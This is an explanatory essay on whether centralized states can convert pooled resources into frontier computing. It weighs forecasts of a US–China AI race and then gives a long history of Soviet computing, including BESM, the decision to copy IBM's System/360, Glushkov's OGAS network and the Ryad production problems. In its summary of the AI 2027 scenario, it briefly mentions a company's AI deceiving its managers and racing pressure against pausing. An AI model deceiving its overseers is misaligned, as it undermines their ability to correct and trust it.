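# Can centralized states turn concentrated resources into frontier computing capability?

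## The worry and the terms needed to test it

A state computing programme is a government's attempt to build computers, or the chips inside them, by directing money, people and factories to the task. The Soviet Union ran such programmes from the late 1940s until its collapse, East Germany ran one in the 1980s, and China runs several now. They usually aim for frontier computing capability, meaning machines that match the fastest in the world at the time, in numbers large enough for regular use. Their record matters again because artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation a set of machines can perform (and, by extension, the machines themselves). Some forecasters fear that an authoritarian state could overtake more cautious competitors by putting its compute into one project and leaving out safety work, the testing, safeguards and research that keep a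 technology from causing serious harm.

### How its proponents put the worry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the worry forcefully in 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, would arrive by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a later grading of his forecasts, places that date in the aggressive tail of expert opinion but notes that other experts' forecasts have moved closer to his. Aschenbrenner expected far stronger systems to follow quickly, and he compared a one- or two-year lead in such systems to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

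He argued that China could take that lead by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre-class chips, which were some way behind the best but good enough. They would cost two or three times as much for the same performance, but he thought a determined state could bear the expense. Electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. A Chinese government willing to take less care than the American one could also get through the last stage faster and finish first. He conceded that Beijing might prove incompetent or stifle the technology with regulation, but he would not count on either.

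*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the fear into a month-by-month fictional scenario. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research. The best researchers join a collective led by an invented company, DeepCent, where they share algorithms, data and machines, and a huge new data centre goes up beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In the first year the collective gets almost half of China's AI compute and more than 80% of new chips. The rest of the compute stays where it is, because it runs social-media recommendations and other services or sits in clusters too small and scattered to help.

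In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent has nearly all of China's AI compute by August 2027. That amounts to 10% of the world's, against 20% for the leading American company and 70% for all American companies together. They call centralization China's "only advantage", but it isn't enough. DeepCent progresses half as fast as its American rival, mostly because it has less compute, and gets within two months of the lead with the help of a stolen American model. The White House also considers concentrating compute, and officials draw up a plan to seize the data centres of the trailing American companies, which would raise the leader's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The leading American company's managers see signs that their AI is deceiving them, but fear that a pause would hand the lead to China.

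The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by the scenario's own forecasters, estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's account of China looks shakier. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for many industries. The same forecasters have since published a recommendation, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040. That plan makes sense only if Beijing can be induced to slow down.

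Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial interest in the matter. Its *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States and its allies tighten their export controls, the legal limits on selling specified technology abroad, and hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months and Beijing uses near-frontier AI in its army, police and economy. The laboratories keep up through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, looser controls and distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pooling resources is not among the causes, and Anthropic argues that state investment has so far failed to free China's chipmakers from the effects of the controls. It also reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had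 published any safety evaluations, though it adds that a close race would tempt American companies to cut corners too.

Four claims lie tangled together here, and each allows a separate check:

1. A state can gather the resources: money, engineers, electricity and machines.
2. Gathered resources become working machines at the frontier.
3. Safety work costs enough that dropping it gives a lead.
4. Authoritarian states are likelier than their competitors to drop it.

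The full worry requires all four claims. Aschenbrenner came close to asserting them all. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a state can gather the resources but deny that this alone closes the gap. Anthropic doubts that a state can turn money into frontier chips while the controls hold, and emphasizes the difference in safety practice. The supposed cost of safety work looks doubtful. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that testing costs perhaps a thousandth as much as a large training run. A careless state that stays behind could still have an accident, but that is a different worry from the fear that it will win.

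### Compute, chips and yield

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly shows the model examples and adjusts those numbers to improve its predictions, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). Engineers rate machines in flops, floating-point operations per second. A chip that sustained one petaflops (10^15 flops) would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over three weeks, provided that no chip waited for another. In practice chips spend a good deal of time waiting, so the connections between them matter as well as the chips themselves. This is why DeepCent struggles in the scenario with a mixture of chip types that do not link up easily.

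AI companies need compute to serve customers as well as to build models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes compute in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) as a critical ingredient of development, training and deployment. Better algorithms can get more out of the same machines, and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit them with about half of past progress. But Anthropic argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the side with more compute tends to find more of them. If that is right, a shortage of compute also slows the algorithmic progress that could help make up for it.

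A modern chip is a sliver of silicon carrying billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Factories make many chips at once on a silicon disc, called a wafer, by building up dozens of patterned layers with machines that project each pattern in light. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a chip, and the share of chips that work is called the yield. If a wafer carries 100 chips, the factory gets 80 good ones at a yield of 80% and 20 at a yield of 20%, for the same expense. At the lower yield, each good chip costs four times as much, and the factory needs four times the wafers and machine time to fill the same order, which may hurt a state more than the extra expense. Engineers raise yield largely by making chips, tracing the faults and making more, so a late starter lacks practice as well as tools.

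Series production, meaning repeated factory manufacture rather than the building of a single prototype, is therefore important. The best engineers in the country can build a prototype from hand-picked parts without regard to cost, and a ministry can announce it and report it to the leadership. That does not mean any factory can make the thousand that users need. Judging a programme by the date of its prototype therefore makes it look more advanced than it is, often by years.

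### How a planned economy ran

In a planned economy the state sets output targets and allocates materials between enterprises. In the Soviet model, which the allied states of eastern Europe copied with variations, party leaders chose the priorities. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these into five-year and annual plans, and for each important material it drew up a balance of expected output against expected claims. Industrial ministries, one for each branch of industry, divided their targets among the enterprises below them. A factory that needed transistors or copper wire had to apply months ahead for an allocation, and the supply authorities assigned it a supplier. Officials also set prices, which had little effect on anyone's decisions.

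This system was poorly suited to making computers. A computer needs processors, memory, disk drives, printers, connectors and programs, and the plants that made them often reported to different ministries, each with its own targets. A late shipment from one plant could stop production at another, which had no alternative supplier. Managers' bonuses depended on meeting output targets, so halting a line to introduce a new model put those bonuses at risk. Planners also tended to set next year's target slightly above this year's result, so prudent managers concealed spare capacity and hoarded materials.

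The system's one strength was its ability to concentrate resources. When the leadership gave a project the highest priority, that project got scarce supplies and the best people first, and everyone else waited. This approach works only while few projects have that priority.

Money was a weak check on all this because of what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. An ordinary firm faces a hard constraint because it closes if it spends more than it earns for long enough. In a socialist economy, the state covered an enterprise's losses through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit, and managers knew that it would. The economist Gérard Roland, in an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that enterprises that could not fail asked for ever more inputs and paid little attention to price.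 This led to general shortage, which shaped how managers, consumers and planners behaved.

A state that tolerates losses can fund a computing programme through ten unprofitable years of learning, which private investors rarely will. It can also spend ten years on a design it should have cancelled in the second year. The budget looks the same in either case, so heavy spending is good evidence that a state can gather resources but no evidence that it can turn them into machines.

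Planners also could not always buy abroad what they lacked at home. In 1949 the United States and its west European allies formed CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, and Japan joined in 1952. Its members kept common lists of arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, including advanced computers and chipmaking tools. They agreed not to sell these to the Soviet bloc (and, on terms that varied, to China) without the other members' consent. CoCom had no treaty behind it. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws, some more strictly than others, and smugglers found gaps. The members dissolved it in 1994. Today's export controls, by contrast, come chiefly from Washington and cover a narrower range of goods, especially advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

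### From a lag to a performance gap

Historians usually report how far behind a programme stood as a lag: the number of years between the leader's first delivery of a product and the follower's delivery of its equivalent. Years are hard to compare across periods, because computing has not always advanced at the same speed. A simple formula converts them. If the leader's performance doubles every D years, then over a lag of L years it doubles L/D times, and the follower is now delivering what the leader delivered L years ago. So

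factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If a state lags the leader by 10 years and computing power doubles every 2 years, roughly the pace at which the number of transistors on a chip grew for decades, the lag spans five doublings and the leader's machines are 2^5 = 32 times as powerful. If the lag is 1 year and the doubling time is 9 months, the lag spans 12/9, or about 1.33, doublings, and the leader's machines are about 2.5 times as powerful.

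The second example uses a current figure from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That growth combines faster chips with more chips, so it should not be used to measure the speed of the fastest single machine. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a one-year lag means a gap of about 3.3 times.

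The formula also converts a gap in compute into a lag, which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American company has twice DeepCent's compute in early 2027. At the recent pace of chip sales, that one doubling is a lag of nine months. With two-year doublings, the same gap would have been a lag of two years. A follower today can thus be much closer in time than the Soviet Union was and still face a serious shortfall. The formula assumes steady growth, which is only roughly true over any decade. A lag is also measured from first deliveries and doesn't show how many machines came after, so production numbers have to accompany it wherever they survive.

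### Why the older cases are only analogies

China today is not a planned economy in the Soviet sense. It still publishes five-year plans, and the Communist Party can put heavy pressure on any company, but most firms choose what to make, buy their inputs at market prices and go bankrupt if they fail. The state steers with investment funds, subsidies, procurement and licences. Alibaba and ByteDance, which both train leading Chinese models, are private companies that compete with each other for customers and engineers. Anthropic lists a lack of revenue and capital among the weaknesses of Chinese laboratories, constraints that mattered little to a Soviet ministry plant. China also remains short of AI chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. But China trades with the whole world, and its companies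 can buy or rent foreign machines on a scale that Soviet planners never could.

The Soviet and East German cases are therefore evidence by analogy, and the analogy fits some failures better than others. A Chinese chipmaker faces much the same physics and learning process as a programme that struggled with yield or the loss of foreign tools. But failures that occurred because one ministry would not deliver parts to another have little relevance to a company in Shenzhen that can order the part by the end of the day. Kornai's soft budget constraint falls somewhere in between. He found it in reforming economies, including China in the 1980s, as well as in strictly planned ones, and a government fund that keeps a failing chip factory open would soften the budget in the same sense, whatever the surrounding market does.

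## Soviet computers before 1970 and the choice to copy IBM

In 1948 the electrical engineer Sergei Lebedev began designing a computer in Feofaniya, a village outside Kiev. The Red Army had retaken Kiev only five years earlier, and much of the city was still in ruins. Lebedev's group got its vacuum tubes from radio factories. By the end of 1951 its computer, called MESM from the Russian for Small Electronic Calculating Machine, was doing regular work at about 50 operations a second. EDSAC, which had been running at Cambridge University since 1949, was more than ten times as fast, but hardly any other laboratory in continental Europe had an electronic computer.

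Lebedev then built a much larger machine, BESM, for the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes a competition that the government set up in January 1950 between the Academy and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction, which was working on a computer named Strela ("arrow"). Both agencies spent heavily, but the ministry also controlled the supply of the cathode-ray tubes that both designs needed for fast memory, and it kept them for Strela. Lebedev's team had to use tubes of mercury instead, which stored numbers as pulses of sound and limited BESM to a fraction of its intended speed. Officials declared Strela the winner in 1954. The ministry built seven, and scientists used them for work on the hydrogen bomb, missile defence and simulated nuclear strikes. Once BESM had faster memory, it reached about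 8,000 operations a second, which made it the fastest computer in Europe, and an improved version also went into production.

The high point was the BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967 and which entered series production the next year. It still used separate transistors while Western makers were moving to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Lebedev's engineers made up for this through the machine's design. The BESM-6 began each instruction before it had finished the previous one (pipelining), and it spread its memory over several banks so that it could read from one while another recovered. It ran at about one million floating-point operations per second. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, ranks it above all but the most powerful Western machines of its day.

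| Soviet machine | In use | Operations a second | American or British machine | In use | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | 1951 | about 50 | EDSAC | 1949 | about 650 |
| BESM, with fast memory | 1955 | about 8,000 | IBM 704 | 1955 | up to 12,000 |
| M-20 | 1958 | about 20,000 | IBM 7090 | 1959 | about 100,000 |
| BESM-6 | 1968 | about 1 million | CDC 6600 | 1964 | up to 3 million |

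Makers measured speed in different ways, so only the large differences in the table mean much. The time lag between comparable machines is more informative. BESM with its fast memory was about two years behind IBM's 701, a roughly equivalent machine that reached customers in 1953. By 1968 the lag had grown to about five years, since the CDC 3600, roughly a match for the BESM-6, had reached customers in 1963. In 1969 Control Data, the American maker of the CDC machines, began delivering the 7600, which was around ten times as fast as the BESM-6.

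Soviet factories made 355 BESM-6s by 1987. That was a respectable number for so large a computer, since Control Data sold only about a hundred 6600s. But that was about 18 a year, and the last one left the factory two years after the American Cray-2 reached nearly 2 gigaflops.

### The industry behind the machines

American computer makers had a ready market, because IBM and its competitors had sold punched-card machines to banks, insurers and government offices for decades. These customers went on to buy computers, along with the card readers, printers and programs that made them useful. The Soviet Union had no large punched-card industry, and Anne Fitzpatrick, introducing Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), gives this as one reason its computer industry always lagged. Demand was also weak. In his memoir, Vladimir Levin, who helped design a large computer called Vesna, recalled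 that people talked endlessly in the mid-1960s about the usefulness of computers, but few if any of them could name a problem of their own that urgently needed one (*An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Russian Virtual Computer Museum).

Each institute designed its own machines and each ministry backed its own institutes. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) examines the archival text of a December 1967 government decree that listed what the factories were to make. In 1970 the Ministry of the Radio Industry alone had to build 800 computers of thirteen models. The Ministry of the Defence Industry was to build a fourteenth model, and the Ministry of Instrument-Making six more. Programs written for one family generally would not run on another, so each group of users had to write its own.

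Users also had trouble getting equipment to go with the processor, even when the industry exceeded its targets. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) cites the planning committee's report for 1971, which put computer output at 879 million rubles, 14% above plan. Most of the excess consisted of parts shipped between plants in the same ministry, plus some small machines for engineers. The larger computers that the economy needed were produced in exactly the planned numbers, including 17 BESM-6s and 450 Minsk-32s. Customers received the Minsk-32s in the barest permitted version because there weren't enough peripherals, such as printers and tape drives, and the BESM-6s had half the memory that users were asking for.

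Software was the weakest part of Soviet computing. In the early 1970s, many Soviet programmers were still writing in machine code, the processor's own numerical instructions. Users maintained and altered their own hardware, so even two computers of the same model might not run each other's programs. Programmers did write several operating systems for the BESM-6, the basic software that runs a computer and its other programs. Levin's claim that nobody in the country would have seriously attempted an original one is unfair to them, but the BESM-6 was a single model with a few dozen installations. IBM had put about 5,000 person-years into the operating system for its new computers.

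### How the government chose IBM

IBM announced its new computers, the System/360 family, in 1964. They ranged from small office machines to large scientific ones, and all ran the same programs, so a customer who outgrew one model could move to a larger one and keep the software.

The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a preliminary design of a similar family, Ryad ("row"). Its models were to range in speed from 10,000 to 1 million operations a second, share one kind of microelectronic component and run each other's programs. Levin credited the idea to Mikhail Sulim, who ran the Radio Ministry's computer department. Lebedev's institute was given the lead but did little more than produce a report of about fifty pages, in which its scientists were rather sceptical of IBM's architecture and of the idea of compatibility. Like most Soviet designers in 1966, they were trying to get existing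 machines into factories and thought those designs would stay useful for years.

There were other Soviet candidates. Bashir Rameev's Ural computers, from Penza, came closest to a compatible family, but his institute had so much production work that it took almost no part in the discussions in Moscow. The Minsk designers, who had a powerful factory, wanted to make only small and medium machines because they expected these to be in most demand. The Radio Ministry's computer officials, the State Committee for Science and Technology and the armed forces wanted large machines as well and blocked the plan. Designers in Yerevan had good ideas but no factory. Kiev's Institute of Cybernetics proposed a computer called Ukraina, but experts in Moscow doubted that Kiev had the production experience, and the institute's director, Viktor Glushkov, was busy with other work.

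In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn considered how closely to follow a foreign model. Many engineers wanted to improve on the general idea, but the commission decided that Soviet engineers would have to reproduce the original's structure exactly, because otherwise its software might not run. A month later Sulim asked Levin to lead the preliminary design, gave him six months and told him to work from the System/360. Sulim hadn't settled on IBM, however. He and the State Committee were more interested in a partnership with French companies, because President de Gaulle was pursuing a policy independent of Washington. The French never made a workable proposal. Levin's team delivered the design in seven volumes that summer, and Dorodnitsyn's commission approved it.

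Soviet designers and scientists told party leaders that the country was far behind the United States in computing. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) quotes a 1967 letter in which a group of young designers told the party's Central Committee that the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in operation, while the United States had more than 40,000. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that American computer output was 22 times the Soviet level and that the computing power of the machines was 65 times as great. If both figures refer to the same machines, the average American computer was about three times as powerful as the average Soviet one.

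Officials and scientists put forward various remedies, which came down to three:

- concentrate everything on Soviet designs;
- buy the best foreign machines and copy them;
- buy licences, with the documentation, equipment and software needed to manufacture a foreign design.

Bodrova and colleagues report that officials rated licensing best on both cost and speed. The Radio Ministry saw licensing as a way to make modern, compatible machines on a common technical base, and its arguments prevailed. Licensing had also become slightly more plausible. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, notes that Washington had loosened its export controls only months before, under pressure from western Europe, and would now allow exports of production lines for slow computers to the Soviet bloc.

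On 30 December 1967 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, signed the secret Decree No. 1180-420, which ordered the ministries to greatly expand production, develop Ryad as a family of compatible machines, and open talks with foreign firms on licences for the best peripherals. It set aside 3 to 4 million rubles in foreign currency over three years to buy foreign equipment for making chips and other semiconductor devices. The planned output of computers and related equipment for 1970 alone was 758 million rubles.

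Until the end of 1969 the Soviet government looked into licences from ICL, the main British computer maker, and from Siemens in West Germany. Both sold machines much like the System/360 and asked for less money than IBM did. Levin blamed the failure of the talks on foreign currency that did not arrive in time and on political quarrels that kept trade with the West unstable. (Soviet tanks had entered Prague in August 1968.) The American embargo ruled out an agreement with IBM, but IBM's documentation was the easiest to get because the company had to supply manuals and programs to customers all over the world. Some of it was on sale, in Russian translation, in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Levin thought IBM didn't mind the copying, since Soviet clones would take business from its German and British competitors in markets it could not enter.

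By the end of 1969 the ministry had to begin drawing up documents for test models, and it settled on the System/360. RAND, an American research institute, was following events through published sources, and a survey in the January 1970 issue of its journal already described Ryad as aiming at compatibility with IBM (Holland, 1970, *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 1*). The ministry had won its argument in 1967 by citing the merits of licensed production, but it ended up copying the System/360 without permission.

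### For and against copying

The argument for copying IBM was mostly about software. A Soviet computer that could run IBM's programs would have an operating system, programming languages and business applications from the start, and a country short of programmers would not have to write them. Levin added that RCA in America, ICL and Siemens had all adopted the same kind of architecture, and he could see nothing in Soviet needs that called for a different one. Any original Soviet family would have been a design on paper with no users. Levin was defending his own project, but he could point out that the European companies later fell further behind IBM, so a licence from one of them would have tied the Soviet Union to a weaker partner.

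The first weakness of the plan was that even a perfect copy would arrive six or seven years behind the original. IBM delivered the first System/360 machines in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies needed until the early 1970s to make anything equivalent. Their industry could not yet supply the machine's components in quantity, and at first their engineers didn't have all the documentation. The engineers also had none of the help from IBM that a licence would have brought. Good designers who spent the 1970s reproducing IBM's decisions were unavailable to work on anything new.

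Cappiello gives the most weight to the damage to research, arguing that the decree crippled a whole branch of Soviet science and made the country dependent on its adversary for new ideas. She cites Sulim, who later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". His regret may support her case less than it seems to, because the alternative that had attracted him in 1967 was French, according to Levin. The sharp conflicts of 1969 that Rameev described to Malinovsky were also about which foreign prototype to choose, IBM's or ICL's. Some of the best-known opponents of the decision, then, objected more to the choice of IBM than to the use of a foreign design.

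### Did copying kill a leading industry?

Many Russian historians and memoirists date the end of independent Soviet computing to the decree of 30 December 1967. In the popular version, the country had world-class computers until officials abandoned them to copy an American design that was not even the best available. Researchers could not check the decree itself until the archive made it accessible in 2025.

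Its contents don't fit the story well. Bodrova and colleagues found no order to wind down Soviet designs, and the BESM-6 and the other Soviet models were all on the production list. The government wanted 24,300 computers by 1975, along with 40 new factories and institutes and 56 rebuilt ones. It expected annual output to rise from 432 million rubles in 1968 to 2.1 billion in 1975. After 1970, Lebedev's institute developed its own supercomputers, the Elbrus series.

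The Soviet Union was also behind before it decided to copy IBM. The count of 1,470 computers against 40,000 dates from 1967, when nobody in the Soviet Union had built a copy of the System/360, and the lag in the most powerful machines had already grown from about two years to five. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that by 1967 the leadership itself accepted that its earlier efforts had failed and that the gap was still growing. Cappiello, who criticizes the decree, agrees that foreign computers were by then far superior. The Soviet Union had an excellent design institute and a handful of other good ones, but its computer industry was small and badly coordinated.

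Copying did do harm, and Bodrova and colleagues themselves blame it for the gradual shrinking of Soviet design work during the 1970s, as the IBM clones pushed out the older models. But it is hard to say how much of the harm came from copying, because the government cut funding at the same time. In June 1969 Ivan Serbin, head of the Central Committee's defence industry department, reported that funding was running at little more than a third of what the decree required. In 1968 builders had finished 90,000 square metres of new plant and laboratories instead of 126,000. Bodrova and Kalinov found that by September 1969 the Instrument Ministry had been allotted 12 million of the extra 68 million rubles it was supposed to receive for construction in 1969 and 1970. Of the twelve factories it was meant to build, three were nearing completion in early 1971 and six had no money.

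Bodrova and colleagues think much of the money went to the new oil and gas fields of western Siberia and Mangyshlak, in Kazakhstan. If so, the leaders made a defensible choice, because oil earned foreign currency and computers did not. The late 1960s would then also be poor evidence about what concentrated resources can achieve in computing, because civilian computers never had top priority. An original Soviet family of machines would have faced the same cuts, and its designers would have had to write all the software as well.

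### Glushkov's network

During the arguments over Ryad, Glushkov was preoccupied with trying to computerise the planned economy. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a military computing specialist, had already proposed a chain of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in war and handle economic problems in peacetime. He appears to have been the first person anywhere to suggest a national computer network for civilian use, according to *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009). *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) says that the military rejected his proposal because it did not want civilian work on its machines.

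Glushkov's version was called OGAS, the Russian initials for a national automated system of accounting and information processing. By the middle of 1964 his group had a design with a main computer centre in Moscow, 200 regional centres in other large cities and about 20,000 terminals at factories and other important sites, all exchanging data in real time over the existing telephone lines. The system would let planners see what each plant was making and adjust the plan, instead of waiting months for reports from enterprises that had an incentive to hide their spare capacity. Glushkov expected the savings to repay the investment fivefold within the first fifteen years, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

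Some people in Washington believed something like this would work. In October 1962 the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, wrote that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, would bring "a tremendous advantage". He warned that self-teaching computers might control whole Soviet industries by 1970. The government set up a panel of experts to study the threat.

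The opposition to OGAS came from the agencies it was supposed to help. Glushkov recalled that his main opponents were the Central Statistical Administration, the planning committee Gosplan and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov. The statisticians collected the country's economic data and the planners turned the data into targets, so a network that did both would have made each agency part of a larger organization. Garbuzov saw the network as a threat to his own ministry. In 1966 the Statistical Administration and the radio industry issued their own pilot project for a state network of computer centres, which Levin dismissed as lacking any concrete conclusions.

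Factory managers also had reasons to resist. According to a declassified CIA report on later attempts at computerised management, they were likely to oppose tightly integrated systems because these left little room for error or obfuscation. Managers who hoarded materials and understated capacity depended on that room. Glushkov suspected that the CIA had a hand in the hostile assessments that slowed him down, but the ministries had enough motives of their own to oppose him without CIA involvement.

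Little happened for several years. In April 1969 the party leadership set up a commission under Vladimir Kirillin, the chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology, to look at the use of computers in management, partly in response to news of ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet later grew. Glushkov then went to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the meeting to 1 October 1970, but the official decision is dated 30 September. Neither Kosygin nor the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, attended. The Politburo approved a computing directorate inside Kirillin's State Committee and a research institute to study management problems, but it did not fund the network. The party congress of 1971 endorsed only the expansion of local systems, and a later, smaller network plan also failed for lack of money.

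The local systems did go ahead, and at the start of 1969 the country had 143 automated control systems in operation, 72 of them running industrial processes. It meant to install 574 within the five-year plan. Each ministry built its own systems, with no connection to those of other ministries and in formats that nobody else could use. Gerovitch blames the structure of the government, in which ministries behaved like separate fiefdoms, unwilling to share information or authority, and used computers to protect the position they already had. Peters likewise blames unregulated competition inside the Soviet state, even though its economy was supposed to run on a single plan.

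OGAS came closer to a pure coordination failure than anything else in Soviet computing, although bad telephone lines and a shortage of computers would have hampered it even if every minister had supported it. The network did not need computers as fast as the best American ones, and equipment was available for hundreds of separate systems. A shortage of machines also can't explain why the ones that were built were incompatible with each other.

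Gerovitch also describes how paperwork grew under the systems that replaced OGAS. About 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Computers probably did not cause all of that increase, but they clearly had not reduced the paperwork. A factory manager had to collect more than 60 signatures to get approval to produce a flat iron.

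## The Unified System, the Soviet bloc's copy of the IBM System/360

The Soviet government ordered a family of compatible computers in December 1967. Its official name was the Unified System (*Edinaya Sistema* in Russian), and its model numbers began with ES, but most people kept calling it Ryad. At the end of 1968 it became a project of the whole Soviet bloc. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland already had their own computer plans, but they reluctantly agreed to develop some of the models and much of the peripheral equipment. The family was to have seven models, from the small ES-1010, which Hungary would make, to the Soviet ES-1060, the counterpart of IBM's largest machines. Planners wanted production to begin in 1970.

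The project did not lack people or money. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) counts 70 to 80 institutes and factories in the basic effort. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) cites Soviet sources who put the workforce at 300,000 across the bloc, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000. Dorodnitsyn had estimated the development cost at 10 billion rubles, nearly $14 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with about $5 billion for the System/360.

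Concentrating the designers was harder. Levin recalled in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Sulim tried to create a lead institute by merging the Moscow institutes that already designed computers. Their directors refused because they had orders for older machines to fill and feared that their institutes would disappear into the new one. The lead institute got going only in autumn 1968, when one of the directors changed his mind and agreed to run it. It filled many of its posts with new graduates.

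### What a clone shares with the original

A computer's instruction set consists of the elementary operations its processor can perform and the numeric code for each. Any machine that gives the same results for the same codes can run the same programs, even if its circuits are different. IBM's manuals set out the System/360's instruction set.

The Ryad designers copied the System/360's instruction set and data formats, including its eight-bit characters, where the BESM-6 had used six bits and the Minsk-32 seven. They also copied the arrangement of processor, memory and channels (the units that pass data to and from disks and printers). The choice had technical merit. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet researchers had found that System/360 programs needed between a third and two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on an existing Soviet computer.

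Goodman describes the Unified System as "effective functional duplication" and adds that nobody had ever copied a large computer so closely that the parts were interchangeable. Levin, defending his own work, insisted that Soviet engineers reproduced only the outer structure and designed everything beneath it themselves. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) largely supports him, concluding that no Ryad computer exactly replicated any IBM model in its arithmetic and storage.

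Most Unified System models carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, called a microprogram, which had to fit the timing of the circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microprograms were practically useless on them. There is some evidence that the designers of the ES-1020 tried them anyway, which may explain why the first machines failed. The initial batch was back at the Minsk factory for redesign within two months. After that, Soviet programmers wrote their own microprograms to imitate the effect of IBM's instructions.

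Western experts judged that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, although operating systems consist of ordinary instructions and should have been easier to copy. Small differences in the hardware caused countless faults, and young programmers disliked the tedious work of translating IBM's code. They also lacked experience in assembling and testing large programs, which they could not learn from manuals. IBM's commands were left in English, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

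### Components, disks and service

The Soviet electronics industry made a close equivalent of the 7400 series, a popular set of chips from the American firm Texas Instruments. At first, even the circuit diagrams were identical. Western factories later diffused a little gold into such chips to make them switch faster, which required precise control of the process. Soviet designers got a similar speed by adding a transistor, probably because their factories could not diffuse gold precisely enough. Yields were low through 1973, and the armed forces had first pick of the good chips.

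Przhijalkovskiy, who became chief engineer of the lead institute in 1971 and later its director, describes the project's supply problems in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The chemical industry could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips, and many chips failed in service. Magnetic coating, precision bearings and good metal plates for disk drives were also in short supply.

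Poland provided something close to a controlled test of how much component quality mattered. Designers in Wrocław built their own model, the ES-1032, with genuine Texas Instruments chips. They fitted the processor, main memory and channels into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. The ES-1032 performed 180,000 operations a second on 23 kilovolt-amperes of power. The ES-1033, which Soviet engineers finished two years later, performed 200,000 on 40 kilovolt-amperes. The architecture was the same, and Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only the quality of the components could explain the difference. The Poles also used better circuit boards and semiconductor memory, so the chips alone do not account for the difference, but Soviet factories could not yet supply these in quantity either. Soviet rules forbade foreign parts that had no domestic equivalent. After a dispute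 that reached the State Planning Committee, the ES-1032 was allowed into the Unified System, but the Soviet Union never imported it.

Disk drives lagged further behind than any other peripheral. Most Ryad computers made by 1977 had Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes or Western ones that held 30. The Bulgarians had bought the recording heads, the most critical part, from the West. In the computer factories, workers wired panels and inserted components by hand and tested the results with voltmeters and oscilloscopes. Western makers used automatic machines for these jobs.

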